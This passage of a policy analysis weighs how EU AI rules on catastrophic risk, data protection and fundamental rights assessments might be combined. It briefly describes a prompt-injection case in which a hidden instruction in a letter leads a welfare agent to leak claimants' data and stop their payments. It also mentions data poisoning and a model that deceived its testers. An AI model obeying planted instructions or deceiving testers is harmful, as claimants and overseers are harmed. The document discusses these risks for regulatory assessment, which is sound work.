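In the example, the catastrophe stands out in the expected loss only because someone gave it a probability of 0.01%, and nobody can check that figure. At 0.0001%, its expected loss would be €100,000, less than 6% of the total. At 1%, it would be €1 billion, and the other risks would barely affect the total. The method also lets speculative entries dominate. Anyone could add a one-in-a-million chance of losing €100 trillion, close to a year of the world's economic output. That entry would add €100 million to the expected loss, more than eight times everything else in the table combined.

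Many critics distrust arguments about AI catastrophes for this reason. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who wanted people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". The paper's title expresses the opposite view, that the worse an event would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell an assessor how to treat a made-up number.

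An assessor can reduce the problem by calculating how probable the catastrophe must be to match the everyday risks. The three everyday risks in the example have an expected loss of €1.7 million. The catastrophe has the same expected loss at a probability of 0.0017%, or about one in 59,000. Experts who can't agree whether the true probability is 0.01% or 0.1% may still agree that it is above this threshold. If so, the catastrophe is the largest risk whichever figure is right. If their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the assessor should say that the ranking is unknown.

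The assessor can also require evidence before a severe harm gets its own decision. Suppose a test shows that a model can help people with basic training carry out several steps in making a dangerous virus. This is evidence of a path to catastrophe, even though it doesn't establish the probability of an attack. Someone who imagines the welfare agent destroying the world economy, but can't describe the steps, has no such evidence. The Code's capability tiers work in roughly this way.

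A requirement for evidence could exclude a real danger that nobody has yet learned to test for. The Code addresses this through the precautionary principle, which it describes as particularly important where scientific data doesn't yet allow a complete assessment. Under the Code, developers should consider how quickly models are improving and spreading when they identify risks. A reasonable compromise is to let weak evidence justify more tests and a separate discussion, but to require stronger evidence for keeping a product off the market.

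### Whether catastrophic risks push out everyday rights

Many civil society organisations fear the opposite, that developers will spend so much effort on catastrophic risks that they neglect harms people already suffer. The drafting of the Code of Practice turned this into a public dispute.

The first draft of the Code of Practice, in late 2024, put cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at the top of its list. "Large-scale illegal discrimination" came last, and privacy was missing. The Centre for Democracy and Technology's European office objected. Its *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024) argued that there was little evidence that current or imminent models made the top risks much worse than existing technology did. Spending heavily on those risks "would be a poor allocation of providers' limited capacities", particularly for small companies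 and open-source projects. CDT Europe wanted the drafters to put the least speculative risks first or state that the order meant nothing.

This is the argument from the 200-hour example with the risks reversed. CDT Europe also assumed that developers have limited capacity and will use it where the rules direct them. Its evidence about dangerous capabilities is old, because developers have released far more capable models since 2024, but the point about limited capacity doesn't depend on that evidence.

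The Code's third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March, according to *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) by BEUC, the European consumer organisation. The draft required developers to assess only four risks, the same four that the final Code specifies. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) lists what became optional. The list includes discrimination, which had been compulsory in the previous draft, as well as privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, major accidents and the stability of the financial system.

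The drafters took the risks to rights seriously but thought other laws could deal with them better, including the GDPR and the AI Act's own rules for systems. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) examines that claim law by law:

- a system built on a powerful model may not count as high-risk, in which case the AI Act's main duties for systems don't apply;
- a provider of a high-risk system must deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information, and a fault in someone else's model may not be one of them;
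- the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users a month in the EU;
- the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights at all.

The drafters also reasoned that a systemic risk must come from the special capabilities of the most advanced models. CDT answered with research showing that larger models can be more prejudiced against African American English, even while they understand it better. This is a good counterexample to the idea that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities, although it concerns only one form of prejudice.

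Some of the AI Act's negotiators joined the protest. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible Commission vice-president, called narrowing the law through a code "dangerous, undemocratic". CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter with other organisations, made a similar complaint about rights and the protection of children.

The dispute is weak evidence that catastrophic risks pushed rights out. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blamed pressure from companies, and report that someone at a workshop defended the change as a way to lighten the burden on AI companies and keep innovation in Europe. The drafters also made major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure optional, which is unlikely if they were trying to make room for every severe danger. The third draft seems to have shortened the list of duties, with rights among the risks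 it dropped.

The final Code of July 2025 restored part of what the critics wanted. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they list possible systemic risks. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on rights and that companies had won important concessions too. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS called the result a significant step.

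The four specified risks still have a stronger position because a developer can't leave them out, whereas it can leave out discrimination. In a frontier safety assessment, someone is therefore more likely to check the work on catastrophic risks, and discrimination may lose time. In a combined document that data protection authorities read most closely, discrimination would probably get more scrutiny and catastrophic risks might lose time. Setting aside separate hours and making a separate decision for each risk would protect whichever one has the weaker enforcement.

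#### Survey experiments on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a related claim, that these narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and political views and registered their hypotheses in advance.

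Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated what AI could cause. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

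In the first and third experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

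The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That is a fair summary for public concern, at least after a single set of headlines, and it counts against the idea that any mention of catastrophe makes people care less about discrimination. It doesn't settle the question for assessors, because people can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but time spent assessing one risk can't be spent on another. To test whether this makes assessments worse, researchers would have to give assessors a fixed number of hours and a mixture of risks, then compare the quality of each part with the work of people who assessed only one risk.

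## Choosing how far to consolidate

EU law already has rules for several degrees of consolidation, and the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act added or changed several of them. The table lists six degrees, roughly from least to most consolidated.

| Degree | What becomes common | Example in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Shared facts | Information about the system | Equality bodies can obtain AI Act documents from market surveillance authorities |
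| Cross-reference | Finished parts of an assessment | A FRIA can cite a DPIA |
| One document | The file or procedure | A medical device's certification includes the AI Act's requirements |
| One reporting channel | The place to send reports | A proposed portal for cyber incidents |
| Deemed compliance | The check itself | Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rules |
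| One authority | The supervisor | The Commission supervises AI in very large online platforms |

### Sharing facts

Suppose an equality body hears that the welfare agent flags too many single parents. Under the amended Article 77, it can ask the national market surveillance authority for the city's FRIA and any other AI Act documents it needs for its work. The authority must provide them without undue delay, getting them from the city if necessary. The city deals with one authority instead of several, and the equality body still reaches its own conclusion.

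This adds a step, because the 2024 Act let such bodies ask providers and deployers directly. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) welcomed a single point of contact but warned that it could be less efficient. They also wanted market surveillance authorities to pass requests on without judging whether the requests were necessary. The final text doesn't settle that point, though its recitals confirm that the requesting bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

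Regulators also need legal permission to share information. The AI Office may use information it obtains through its new investigative powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, which could make it hard to pass evidence of a data breach to a data protection authority for a GDPR case. In July 2026, Europe's data protection authorities asked for an EU legal basis for exchanging information with other regulators, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy* reported. The EDPB wrote to the Commission about it in November, and on 2 December it published a final *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements*. Two regulators can use such an agreement to settle whom to contact and how fast to reply, but it can't give them legal powers they don't already have.

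### Citing a DPIA in a FRIA

The amended Article 27(4) lets a deployer cite or reproduce the relevant sections of its DPIA in its FRIA, but only where the DPIA already meets one of Article 27's obligations. The city could probably cite its DPIA for how a claim moves through the office, but probably not for how staff oversee the agent or how a stopped payment affects a claimant's children, unless the DPIA happened to cover these.

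EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine digital rights and human rights organisations, accepts cross-references where the DPIA covers the same issue. The organisations fear that deployers will claim the DPIA covers everything and skip some or all of the FRIA. They report, without giving figures, that most controllers concentrate on data security in their DPIAs. One of the nine, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), had recommended cross-references in its guide to FRIAs. In its own *AI Omnibus* (2026), ECNL welcomed the survival of the FRIA, which some companies had wanted to abolish.

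So even organisations that opposed the amendments as a whole can accept this rule. They doubt whether anyone will enforce its condition, and that doubt is reasonable because the AI Act itself sets no fine for a city that fails to carry out a FRIA.

Citing the DPIA in the FRIA saves more work than copying from it, but the city sends the market surveillance authority only the FRIA. An official who finds only a reference to "section 4 of the DPIA" can't check the claim without requesting that document. A copied passage avoids this problem, but it goes out of date when the city revises the original. The city could copy the passage, add its date and version, and review both documents whenever it changes either.

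### Using one file or procedure

A company that makes AI software for finding tumours in scans may need an outside body to certify the software as a medical device. Under the amended Article 43(3), the AI Act's requirements become part of that certification. The company can also build its AI risk management and quality control into the systems it already runs under product law. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to do this. Every AI Act requirement still applies, so the saving comes from having one procedure and one set of records.

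A certifier may know medical devices but not AI. Bodies that already certify products can at first check the AI requirements without a separate AI Act designation, if an authority has already assessed their independence and competence against some of the Act's criteria. They must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028. A body that certifies under several product laws needs only one application and one unified assessment. This removes duplication for certifiers too, but a company should still ask who on the certifier's team can test a model for bias.

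Some organisations apply the same idea to a city's duties by joining the DPIA and the FRIA in one template.

### Reporting incidents through one channel

Incident reports come after an assessment, when something has gone wrong. A single channel could therefore exist even if every assessment stayed separate.

If the letter with a hidden instruction makes the agent leak claimants' details and suspend their payments, the city must report the leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it. If the developer runs the agent as a cloud service, NIS2 requires a first warning to the national cybersecurity authorities within 24 hours. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the developer may also have to report a serious incident to the AI Office, usually within 15 days.

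The Commission's data omnibus, a separate proposal from the AI amendments, would create a single entry point for incident reports, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* describes the principle as "report once, share many". It lists six sets of rules that the entry point would cover, including the GDPR, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act is not among them, so the developer would still report to the AI Office separately.

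The proposal would not change NIS2's reasons for reporting, the content of the reports or the deadlines, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. ENISA would make some initial checks and forward each report to the right national authority. Companies would no longer have to spend time finding the right authority and form during an emergency, but they would still have to work out which rules apply.

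DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) argues that this isn't enough. The technology industry association wants the portal to cover the AI Act too, with one template and better aligned deadlines, because the current deadlines make companies file updates too early. This would save far more work. But a shared template written for data leaks and network failures might leave little room to describe a model that deceived its testers, and officials could overlook such a report among thousands of routine ones. The portal would also collect details of unfixed security weaknesses from across Europe, which would make it an attractive target for hackers.

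National governments have other objections. Tar and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform* that the Commission's design keeps direct ties between companies and national regulators. ENISA presented possible designs at a workshop in February 2026 with more than 150 participants from member states. According to the debrief in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a portal could technically handle the different legal and national requirements.

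A working paper from the Council of the EU instead proposed a public website where companies could look up when, where and how to report, though they would still send each report to the national authorities. CENTR, the association of Europe's national internet domain registries, opposes a single EU portal and prefers national ones. It complains that some governments want to reduce even the national portals to "information points".

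None of this is law yet. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's *Raadscompromis Omnibus Digitaal oktober 2026* (2026). The position includes a new approach to incident reporting, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Four days later, the European Parliament still had no position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Until the two agree on a text, organisations must keep using the existing channels.

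### Counting one check as another

Under deemed compliance, a company carries out one check and the law treats a second as done. This saves more work than sharing a document, but if the first check misses something, no second check will find it.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

The new Article 42(3) repeats the Cyber Resilience Act's rule that a high-risk system can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. According to Recital 19 of the amendments, legislators wanted to make the rule more visible.

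Whether this is safe depends on whether both laws cover the same attacks. For ordinary intrusions they largely do. If someone could get into the agent through a weak login page or an outdated code library, a competent product security test should find the weakness under either law. Attacks on the model itself are harder to catch with ordinary tests:

- A hidden instruction arrives in a letter that the agent is supposed to read, so the login page and the encryption can work perfectly while the agent obeys the attacker.
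- Poisoned training data does its damage before the developer finishes the product, and a list of software components may not include the data.
- An attacker who gets claimants' details by questioning the model doesn't have to break any encryption, because the model gives them away in its answers.

The Cyber Resilience Act's general requirements are broad enough to cover these attacks but don't name them. Under its recitals, makers of high-risk AI should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A city buying the agent should therefore ask for test results for each kind of attack as well as the declaration.

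The rule covers only cybersecurity, so the developer must still show that the agent is accurate and robust. It also doesn't help a developer that offers the agent purely as a cloud service, because such a service has no declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act.

#### Equivalent protection in product law

Article 2(13), which puts Recital 5 into effect, applies to high-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. The Commission can limit specific AI Act duties where the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. These limits must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt rules naming the systems and duties concerned, and the Parliament or the Council can block them. The duties it can limit belong mostly to providers and sellers, and none belong to deployers. The welfare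 agent isn't affected, since no such product law covers it.

Recital 37 describes bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness as risks specific to AI, and concludes that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it. If that is right, few duties will have a true equivalent, and there may be little to remove. For example, a rule on the electrical safety of a heart monitor is no substitute for checking whether its AI misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The Commission should therefore compare the duties one at a time.

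#### Moving machinery to its own law

Legislators moved the rules for AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation. Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because it keeps a machine safe or is itself a machine. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for such AI to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties for AI in other products begin. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can follow those written for the AI Act.

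A company that builds an industrial robot with an AI emergency stop would then follow one main law. EDRi objects that the risks of AI don't fit into separate product laws, and that machinery law wasn't designed for problems such as bias or the surveillance of workers. It also fears that other industries will ask for the same treatment. ECNL doubts that existing machinery law is enough, although the duty to add AI requirements partly addresses this concern.

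The list of rules that the Commission must carry over leaves a gap because it omits Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, including an employer's duty to tell workers about a high-risk system. EDRi's concern about surveillance is weaker, because the AI Act separately lists systems for monitoring and evaluating workers as high-risk, and the machinery change should not affect that listing.

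### Putting assessments under one authority

The Commission already supervises very large online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The amended Article 75 gives its AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built into them. Under Recital 32, assessment of such a system starts with the platform's own DSA risk assessment, safeguards and audit.

Suppose a social network with 100 million users in the EU adds an AI system that chooses which posts people see. Commission officials would start with the network's DSA assessment and could ask the AI Office about any assessment under the AI Act. The network wouldn't have to explain the feature from scratch to two authorities. The AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act, so this isn't deemed compliance.

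Although the officials work for the same institution, Recital 32 allows them to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a DSA investigation revealed that the system manipulated teenagers, the AI Office might have to collect the evidence again. The rule protects companies from facing charges based on information they handed over for another purpose, but it removes much of the benefit of a single supervisor.

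Starting with a DSA assessment could also narrow an official's review. The assessment covers the effects of a whole service, so it might give only a paragraph to a technical weakness in one AI system, and the official might not look further.

Also, if a single authority does nothing, nobody else can act. The EDPB and EDPS agreed that central supervision would help with AI systems of this kind, but doubted that a duty to cooperate would be enough if the AI Office didn't want to act. The final law lets national authorities request action and receive a reasoned answer, but not take over the case. It also promises the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

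### How much protection a saving is worth

The Commission justified the amendments by pointing to late standards and higher-than-expected compliance costs. It presented the amendments as a way to reduce those costs without lowering protection. The EDPB and EDPS supported that aim, provided protection was not lowered, but they commented only on the parts most relevant to personal data. They took no position on citing a DPIA in a FRIA, on deemed compliance for cybersecurity or on machinery.

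The two bodies did weigh one proposed saving against its risks. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. It estimated that the change would have saved at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total. The two bodies called the savings negligible and warned that the change would give providers a reason to misuse the exemption.

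Legislators kept the registration duty but shortened the entry. According to EDRi and ECNL, providers no longer have to state publicly why they consider the system exempt or in which countries it is available. The public can still find out that a provider has claimed an exemption but cannot judge whether the claim is sound.

EDRi and ECNL also object to how the EU made the law. They argue that the Commission consulted mainly companies, did not properly assess the effect on fundamental rights, and reopened rules that had not yet begun to apply. These criticisms explain why both organisations distrust later promises that guidance will fill the gaps, but they don't show that every amendment weakens protection.

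ECNL considers the data omnibus a bigger threat, because the AI Act borrows terms from the GDPR. The Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which would depend on whether the organisation holding the data could identify the person. A developer could then argue that its system uses no personal data and so doesn't profile anyone. Systems that profile people can never use the exemption from the high-risk rules, so this argument could open the exemption to the developer. A change to the GDPR could therefore remove duties under the AI Act without anyone amending that Act.

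The Council's position keeps the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But common definitions carry a mistake or loophole from one law into the next, even as they save assessors work, so the problem would return with any later change to a shared term.

### What should decide the choice

The choice should depend on how closely two assessments match in four respects: who must carry them out, what they examine, what expertise they need and how easily assessors can measure the risks.

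An organisation responsible for both assessments can write one document and correct it when something changes. If the duties fall on different organisations, a joint document makes it unclear who must fix a mistake. For example, a city that uses a developer's model can't promise to repair it, and the developer can't promise that the city's caseworkers will question the model's scores.

What is being assessed matters because a finding about one thing may not hold for another. If two laws both cover the installed agent, one security test of it can serve both. But a safety test of the model can't replace an assessment of how one welfare office treats its claimants.

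One person or authority may not have the expertise to judge every part of a consolidated assessment. A lawyer may be able to write both the DPIA and the FRIA with help from the welfare office, but would struggle to tell whether a biological weapons test had revealed everything a model could do.

How measurable the risks are determines whether assessors can safely divide the same hours between them or rate them on the same scale. Assessors can usually do this for two kinds of security weakness, but they can't for a data leak and a loss of human control.

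The table applies these tests to the welfare agent.

| Assessments | Same duty-holder | Same object | Same expertise | Similar measurability | Suitable degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA and FRIA | Yes, the city | Largely | Partly | Largely | Cross-references or one document, with separate findings |
| Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act cybersecurity, for installed software | Yes, the developer | Yes | Largely | Largely | Deemed compliance, if someone has tested for attacks on the model |
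| FRIA and the developer's conformity assessment | No | Partly | Partly | Largely | Shared facts |
| The city's DPIA and the frontier safety assessment | No | No | No | No | Shared facts |

The tests can conflict. A frontier developer that trains its model on people's conversations may have to do both a DPIA and a frontier safety assessment itself. The duty-holder is then the same, but the two assessments still need very different expertise, and the risks they cover differ greatly in how measurable they are. The developer can describe the model and its data once for both assessments, but it should assign the assessments to different people, with separate staff time and a separate decision for each.

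## Combining data protection and fundamental rights assessments in one document

Organisations have more experience of combining the DPIA and the FRIA than any other two AI assessments. These two are also more alike than most, so one is less likely to crowd out the other. If that happens even here, a frontier safety assessment would probably be crowded out more in the same document.

The most developed example comes from Catalonia, where the data protection authority, APDCAT, supervises public bodies and private organisations with public functions. APDCAT reports that a working group of data protection officers, led by the law professor Alessandro Mantelero, has been developing a FRIA method since 2024 and has tried it in five real cases. The group then began combining the method with the DPIA, and APDCAT describes this as a way to reduce the burden on organisations.

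### What the Catalan template combines

The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* opens with yes-or-no questions. The city would say whether the agent uses personal data, whether it uses AI, whether the AI Act bans the practice, whether the agent could affect fundamental rights, and whether a less intrusive method would give the same results.

The city then describes the project once for both assessments. It lists each type of data, where the data comes from and how long the city keeps it. It also explains what happens to the data, how the AI system works and who takes part. Next, it works out which of the two assessments it needs. The form then divides, with a separate risk analysis for each assessment.

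| Part of the form | Pages | Number of pages | Serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents and opening questions | 1–3 | 3 | Both |
| Description of the project | 4–12 | 9 | Both |
| Whether each assessment is necessary | 13–19 | 7 | Each separately |
| Necessity, legal basis and data protection principles | 20–33 | 14 | DPIA |
| People's rights over their data | 34–41 | 8 | DPIA |
| Data security | 42–59 | 18 | DPIA |
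| Fundamental rights | 60–64 | 5 | FRIA |

With two separate forms, the city would complete the nine-page description twice. The combined form therefore saves about an eighth of the pages, although some pages take far longer than others. Consistency may be worth more, because the two assessments can't describe different versions of the agent.

The DPIA fills 40 pages and the FRIA five. Data security alone takes up more than three times as much space as the whole FRIA. The page counts exaggerate any crowding out of the FRIA, because much of the DPIA consists of separate questions about separate legal duties, while in the FRIA an assessor uses the same few tables for every right at stake. The FRIA's brevity is also partly deliberate. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that, according to Mantelero's university, the early cases had shown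 that the procedure could do without long checklists.

The division of the risk analysis matters more. In the DPIA part, the headings for rating impact and probability before and after safeguards all come under data security. Other risks to people are covered in about two pages of the section on necessity. If a claimant lost a benefit because of a wrong score calculated from accurate, well-protected data, that harm would therefore appear mainly in the FRIA part. This works for the city, which must complete both parts, but a company that needs only a DPIA could skip the last five pages and miss the harm, even though a DPIA should cover it under the GDPR.

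### How an assessor rates each right

On 7 October 2026 APDCAT released free software that guides an organisation through a FRIA. It covers only the FRIA, and APDCAT has a separate application for DPIAs, so no single tool yet supports the combined form. According to Rijo, the program has six steps and runs entirely on the user's own computer.

The city would start by naming the agent and the models inside it, and then answer six questions about the system. It would select the rights that the agent could affect, such as non-discrimination and social security. For each right, it would choose low, medium, high or very high on four points:

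- probability, or how likely the harm is;
- exposure, or how many people it could reach;
- gravity, or how bad it would be for them;
- effort, or how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

Probability and exposure determine the likelihood of the harm, and gravity and effort determine its severity. A final table combines likelihood and severity into the overall risk to that right. The city then adds safeguards and repeats the ratings to find the residual risk.

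Suppose the agent wrongly flags single parents. The city rates the probability as high, the exposure as medium, and both the gravity and the effort as high, because an appeal takes months. It then requires a caseworker to check a claimant's payslips before stopping any payment. This may lower the probability to medium, but it doesn't change the gravity or the effort, because a family whose benefit the city still stops by mistake is no better off. An assessor who lowered all four ratings would have to explain why.

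Mantelero set out the same kind of rating in a May 2026 note for the European Commission's research ethics team. The note helps researchers applying for EU funding assess AI projects. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that assessors following the note rate the risk to each right separately, without numerical scores or averaging across rights, so low risks to some rights can't hide a very high risk to another.

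The Commission does not treat the note as official guidance. The note's web sources date from early 2024, and it leaves out the 2026 amendments to the AI Act. Mantelero also developed the Catalan method, so its similarity to the note is not independent support.

In an award entry, the Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025) listed the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities among the bodies that had adopted its FRIA model. This shows that authorities want a ready-made method. Someone would have to try the model and an ordinary DPIA on the same systems to learn whether assessors find more harms with the model.

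### What privacy professionals say about combining them

Interviews give some idea of how organisations might use a combined form. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) draws on interviews with 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries, held between February and April 2025. Nineteen worked in Europe, counting Russia and Turkey. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations, and let participants correct the transcripts before analysing them by theme.

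Sixteen participants didn't know about FRIAs or hadn't done one, five had done one, and five didn't say. The low number who had done one is unsurprising, because the AI Act's duty to do FRIAs had not begun and some participants worked outside the EU.

#### Who should do a FRIA

Wairimu and colleagues do not report how many participants favoured each option for who should carry out FRIAs. A privacy manager in Brazil feared that assessing fundamental rights might mean "invading some other team's scope". Participants disagreed even about who should be responsible for a DPIA. Some named the data protection officer, while others thought the people running the project should do it and the officer should only review it.

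The Catalan authority recommends a team that understands AI, fundamental rights and risk management. In practice, organisations may rely on one person instead. A consultant in Lithuania told Wairimu and colleagues that in "99% of the cases" an organisation gives its data protection duties to just one person. That figure is an impression, not a measurement, but a privacy engineer in the United States also said that one businessperson usually completes the assessment. If that person also receives the FRIA, a combined form would reduce some of the writing but would not provide the missing expertise.

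#### Savings and fears

Eight participants discussed combining the DPIA and the FRIA. An Italian privacy lawyer expected that widening the DPIA to meet the FRIA's requirements would save time and money, but warned against treating the two as identical. A data protection expert in Germany spoke of "assessment fatigue" and preferred to build on what an organisation already has.

The researchers also asked about a broader assessment that would combine privacy, security and human rights. Of the 23 participants who discussed it, 13 raised difficulties and eight saw benefits. One adviser thought it would help an organisation see how one risk amplifies another. Others expected it to run to perhaps 100 pages, or to be too general to help the people building the system.

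A Dutch privacy adviser gave the clearest account of crowding out. The adviser has found that including a DPIA in a company's general business impact analysis is usually counterproductive, because managers then reduce it to one or two performance indicators. This is one person's view, but it suggests that risks more familiar to managers can crowd out even privacy, which is easier to document than a catastrophe.

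Twelve of the 26 participants had no explicit standard for a good DPIA, and nine judged it by whether it was complete. Someone who checks for completeness will accept a combined form once every field is filled in, even if some entries are thin. Combining the assessments also doesn't make people resolve conflicts between them. Only nine of the 25 who discussed trade-offs said they assessed them, so a FRIA that calls for ethnicity data and a DPIA that calls for less data could end up in the same document without anyone choosing between them.

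On the other hand, seven participants complained of weak enforcement by data protection authorities, and several had seen no follow-up on completed DPIAs. If authorities seldom read DPIAs, assessors have less reason to spend most of their hours on privacy than they did in the invented 200-hour example. The EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), wants oversight authorities to have enough money, staff and technical support. Better funding would improve the parts of a combined file that authorities chose to read.

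Wairimu and colleagues don't generalise from such a small sample, and nobody checked the participants' accounts of their own work. The participants also all came from the privacy field. Specialists in discrimination or social rights might be less confident that a wider DPIA would address their subject well.

### Whether a DPIA leaves room for other rights

The law already requires a DPIA to consider rights besides data protection, but in the Commission note, Mantelero argues that assessors pay them limited attention in practice. He adds that assessors who consider other rights through a DPIA tend to justify their decisions in data protection terms, which obscures their reasoning about those rights. For example, the city might write that the agent uses only the data it needs, which addresses privacy but not whether single parents face more investigations than other claimants.

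This finding rests largely on Mantelero's own earlier work. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) describes the attention given to other rights as "minimal" and cites *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment (HRIA)* (Mantelero and Esposito, 2021).

In the legal opinion *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, Lawrence-Archer (2023) also considered it likely that DPIAs in practice stress data security over broader rights, and EDRi has made the same complaint. A researcher in Germany told Wairimu and colleagues that many people involved in DPIAs worry only about outside hackers. But practice varies. Of the 22 participants who explained how they identify risks, seven started from possible harm to people and five from data protection principles or goals.

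The claim is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring how much of each completed DPIA deals with other rights. That would be hard because many organisations keep their DPIAs private.

#### Overlap or duplication

Mantelero also disputes the suggestion by Graux and colleagues, in their study for the European Parliament, that the two duties duplicate each other. He argues that the duties meet only when an AI system uses personal data and the deployer is also the controller. Even then, the FRIA complements the DPIA under Article 27, so the law doesn't require the same work twice. An organisation that repeats the work has applied the rules badly, which can happen with cybersecurity duties too. He considers the separate supervisors a minor problem, partly because several countries have also made their data protection authority a market surveillance authority.

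This reading of the law is convincing, but an organisation still has to find out which parts it can reuse, and a small one may have nobody who knows. Both sides recommend a joint template, so in practice they disagree less than it seems.

Legislators could abolish the FRIA without loss if it duplicated the DPIA. If the two only overlap, abolishing the FRIA would end the required check on systems that use no personal data, such as the one that sends ambulances to districts. For other systems, it would leave non-discrimination and social rights to the DPIA, where they may get little attention. Mantelero adds that the rights would remain in force, so organisations would learn of their mistakes later, from lawsuits and expensive redesigns. He helped create the combined model, so he has an interest in this debate. He reports positive first results from testing the model but gives no figures.

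### Separate templates at EU level

Two EU bodies have written separate templates for the two assessments. The EDPB's DPIA template (2026) has predefined fields meant to prompt complete answers and save time. The Commission's AI Office wrote the draft FRIA template with help from the EU's rights agency, and it is open for comment until 15 January 2027. A draft notice explains which deployers must do a FRIA, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's.

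The European Commission says the AI Office may choose a mix of countries, sectors and sizes if too many deployers have volunteered to try the draft. The trial could also produce better evidence on crowding out if the AI Office asked some volunteers to write the FRIA alone and others to write it alongside a DPIA, then compared how many serious harms each group found.

Once the Commission adopts the final template, deployers will have to use it. A Catalan city that had completed the combined form would need to move its FRIA answers into the Commission's form, citing or copying its DPIA where the amended Article 27(4) allows. The city could use its ratings for each right to support its answer on specific risks of harm, but Article 27 doesn't require them. For now, the Catalan form is more useful as a working file than as a document to submit.

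#### The planned joint guidelines

The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines that could make a single document easier to defend. EDPB legal officer Gintarė Pažereckaitė discussed their planned content at a conference in Dublin. Roccia (2026), in *A view from Brussels*, reports that the guidelines should recognise the difference between a general DPIA and a FRIA on a specific case, but could still let organisations cover both in one document.

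That was in June 2026, when Roccia expected a draft soon and thought the final version could follow by the end of the year. No draft appears to have come out by early December. The EDPB published the first draft of its guidelines on the Digital Services Act on 11 September 2025 and the final version just over a year later, on 17 September 2026. At that pace, a joint draft published in January 2027 would become final in early 2028, after the FRIA duty starts. Until then, a city that keeps one file should be able to show each authority a complete assessment under the law that authority enforces.

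### What this means for catastrophic risk

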